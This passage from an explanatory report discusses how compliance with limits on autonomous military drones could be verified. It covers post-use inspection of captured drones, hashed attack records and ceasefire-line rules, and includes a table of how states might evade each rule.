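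Rivals can go further if each can see when the other breaks a rule. Suppose they play the original game every month, with s = 5 and e = 2, and each drops human approval as soon as it catches the other cheating. A rival caught after one month of cheating has gained 3, then loses 2 a month, so it is worse off within two months. A rival caught after six months has gained 18, which takes nine months of losses to cancel. Quick detection can therefore partly replace trust, although a short war might end before the cheating rival lost anything.

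Autonomy is difficult to detect because it can be a software setting that doesn't change how a drone looks. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) therefore proposes checking drones after use instead of inspecting factories. Reactions faster than a person's would suggest autonomy, as would hundreds of drones adapting together to events. Captured drones can reveal more. A drone that cannot receive commands almost certainly attacked without an operator, and one without a specialised AI chip probably could not choose targets. But a working radio doesn't prove that anybody used it, and a drone may destroy or encrypt the evidence. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia used a similar method, and they were lucky that the data was unencrypted.

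In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) proposes keeping secure records of attacks by uncrewed vehicles to show that a person made the decision to attack. A state could protect each record by lodging a short code computed from it with an international body on the day of the attack. The record would stay secret, but if inspectors later asked for it, they could detect any alteration because the altered record would produce a different code. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose adding routine site inspections and relying on national intelligence services to notice violations large enough to matter.

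| Rule | What others could check | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Every armed drone can receive an abort command | Captured drones | Fit a receiver that nobody uses |
| A person authorises each attack | Secure records, after an incident | Have somebody approve without looking |
| No armed drones within 20 km of a ceasefire line | Radar tracks and wreckage | Blame jamming for the ones that cross |
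| Weapons pause after three shots | The timing of shots in a clash | Change the setting once war begins |

The ceasefire-line rule is the easiest to verify because it limits where drones go, which radar can show, rather than how their software works. Rules about judgment are harder to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

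Governments have often accepted limits they could not verify. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University reviewed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. This shows that states will sign such treaties, but it does not show that they will obey them. Where cheating is likely, the Centre recommends giving priority to "access depth" and "agreement triggers", which mean roughly how much inspectors may see and what sets off an inspection.

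ICRAC (2018), a group of scholars who campaign for arms control of robotic weapons, wants a universal norm requiring a human decision for each use of force. It would accept narrow, clearly defined exceptions, but never for autonomous attacks on people. Secure records of these decisions would make it possible to check compliance, and timestamps could also help expose rubber-stamping. States have not agreed to keep such records, and the Geneva text no longer mentions traceability.
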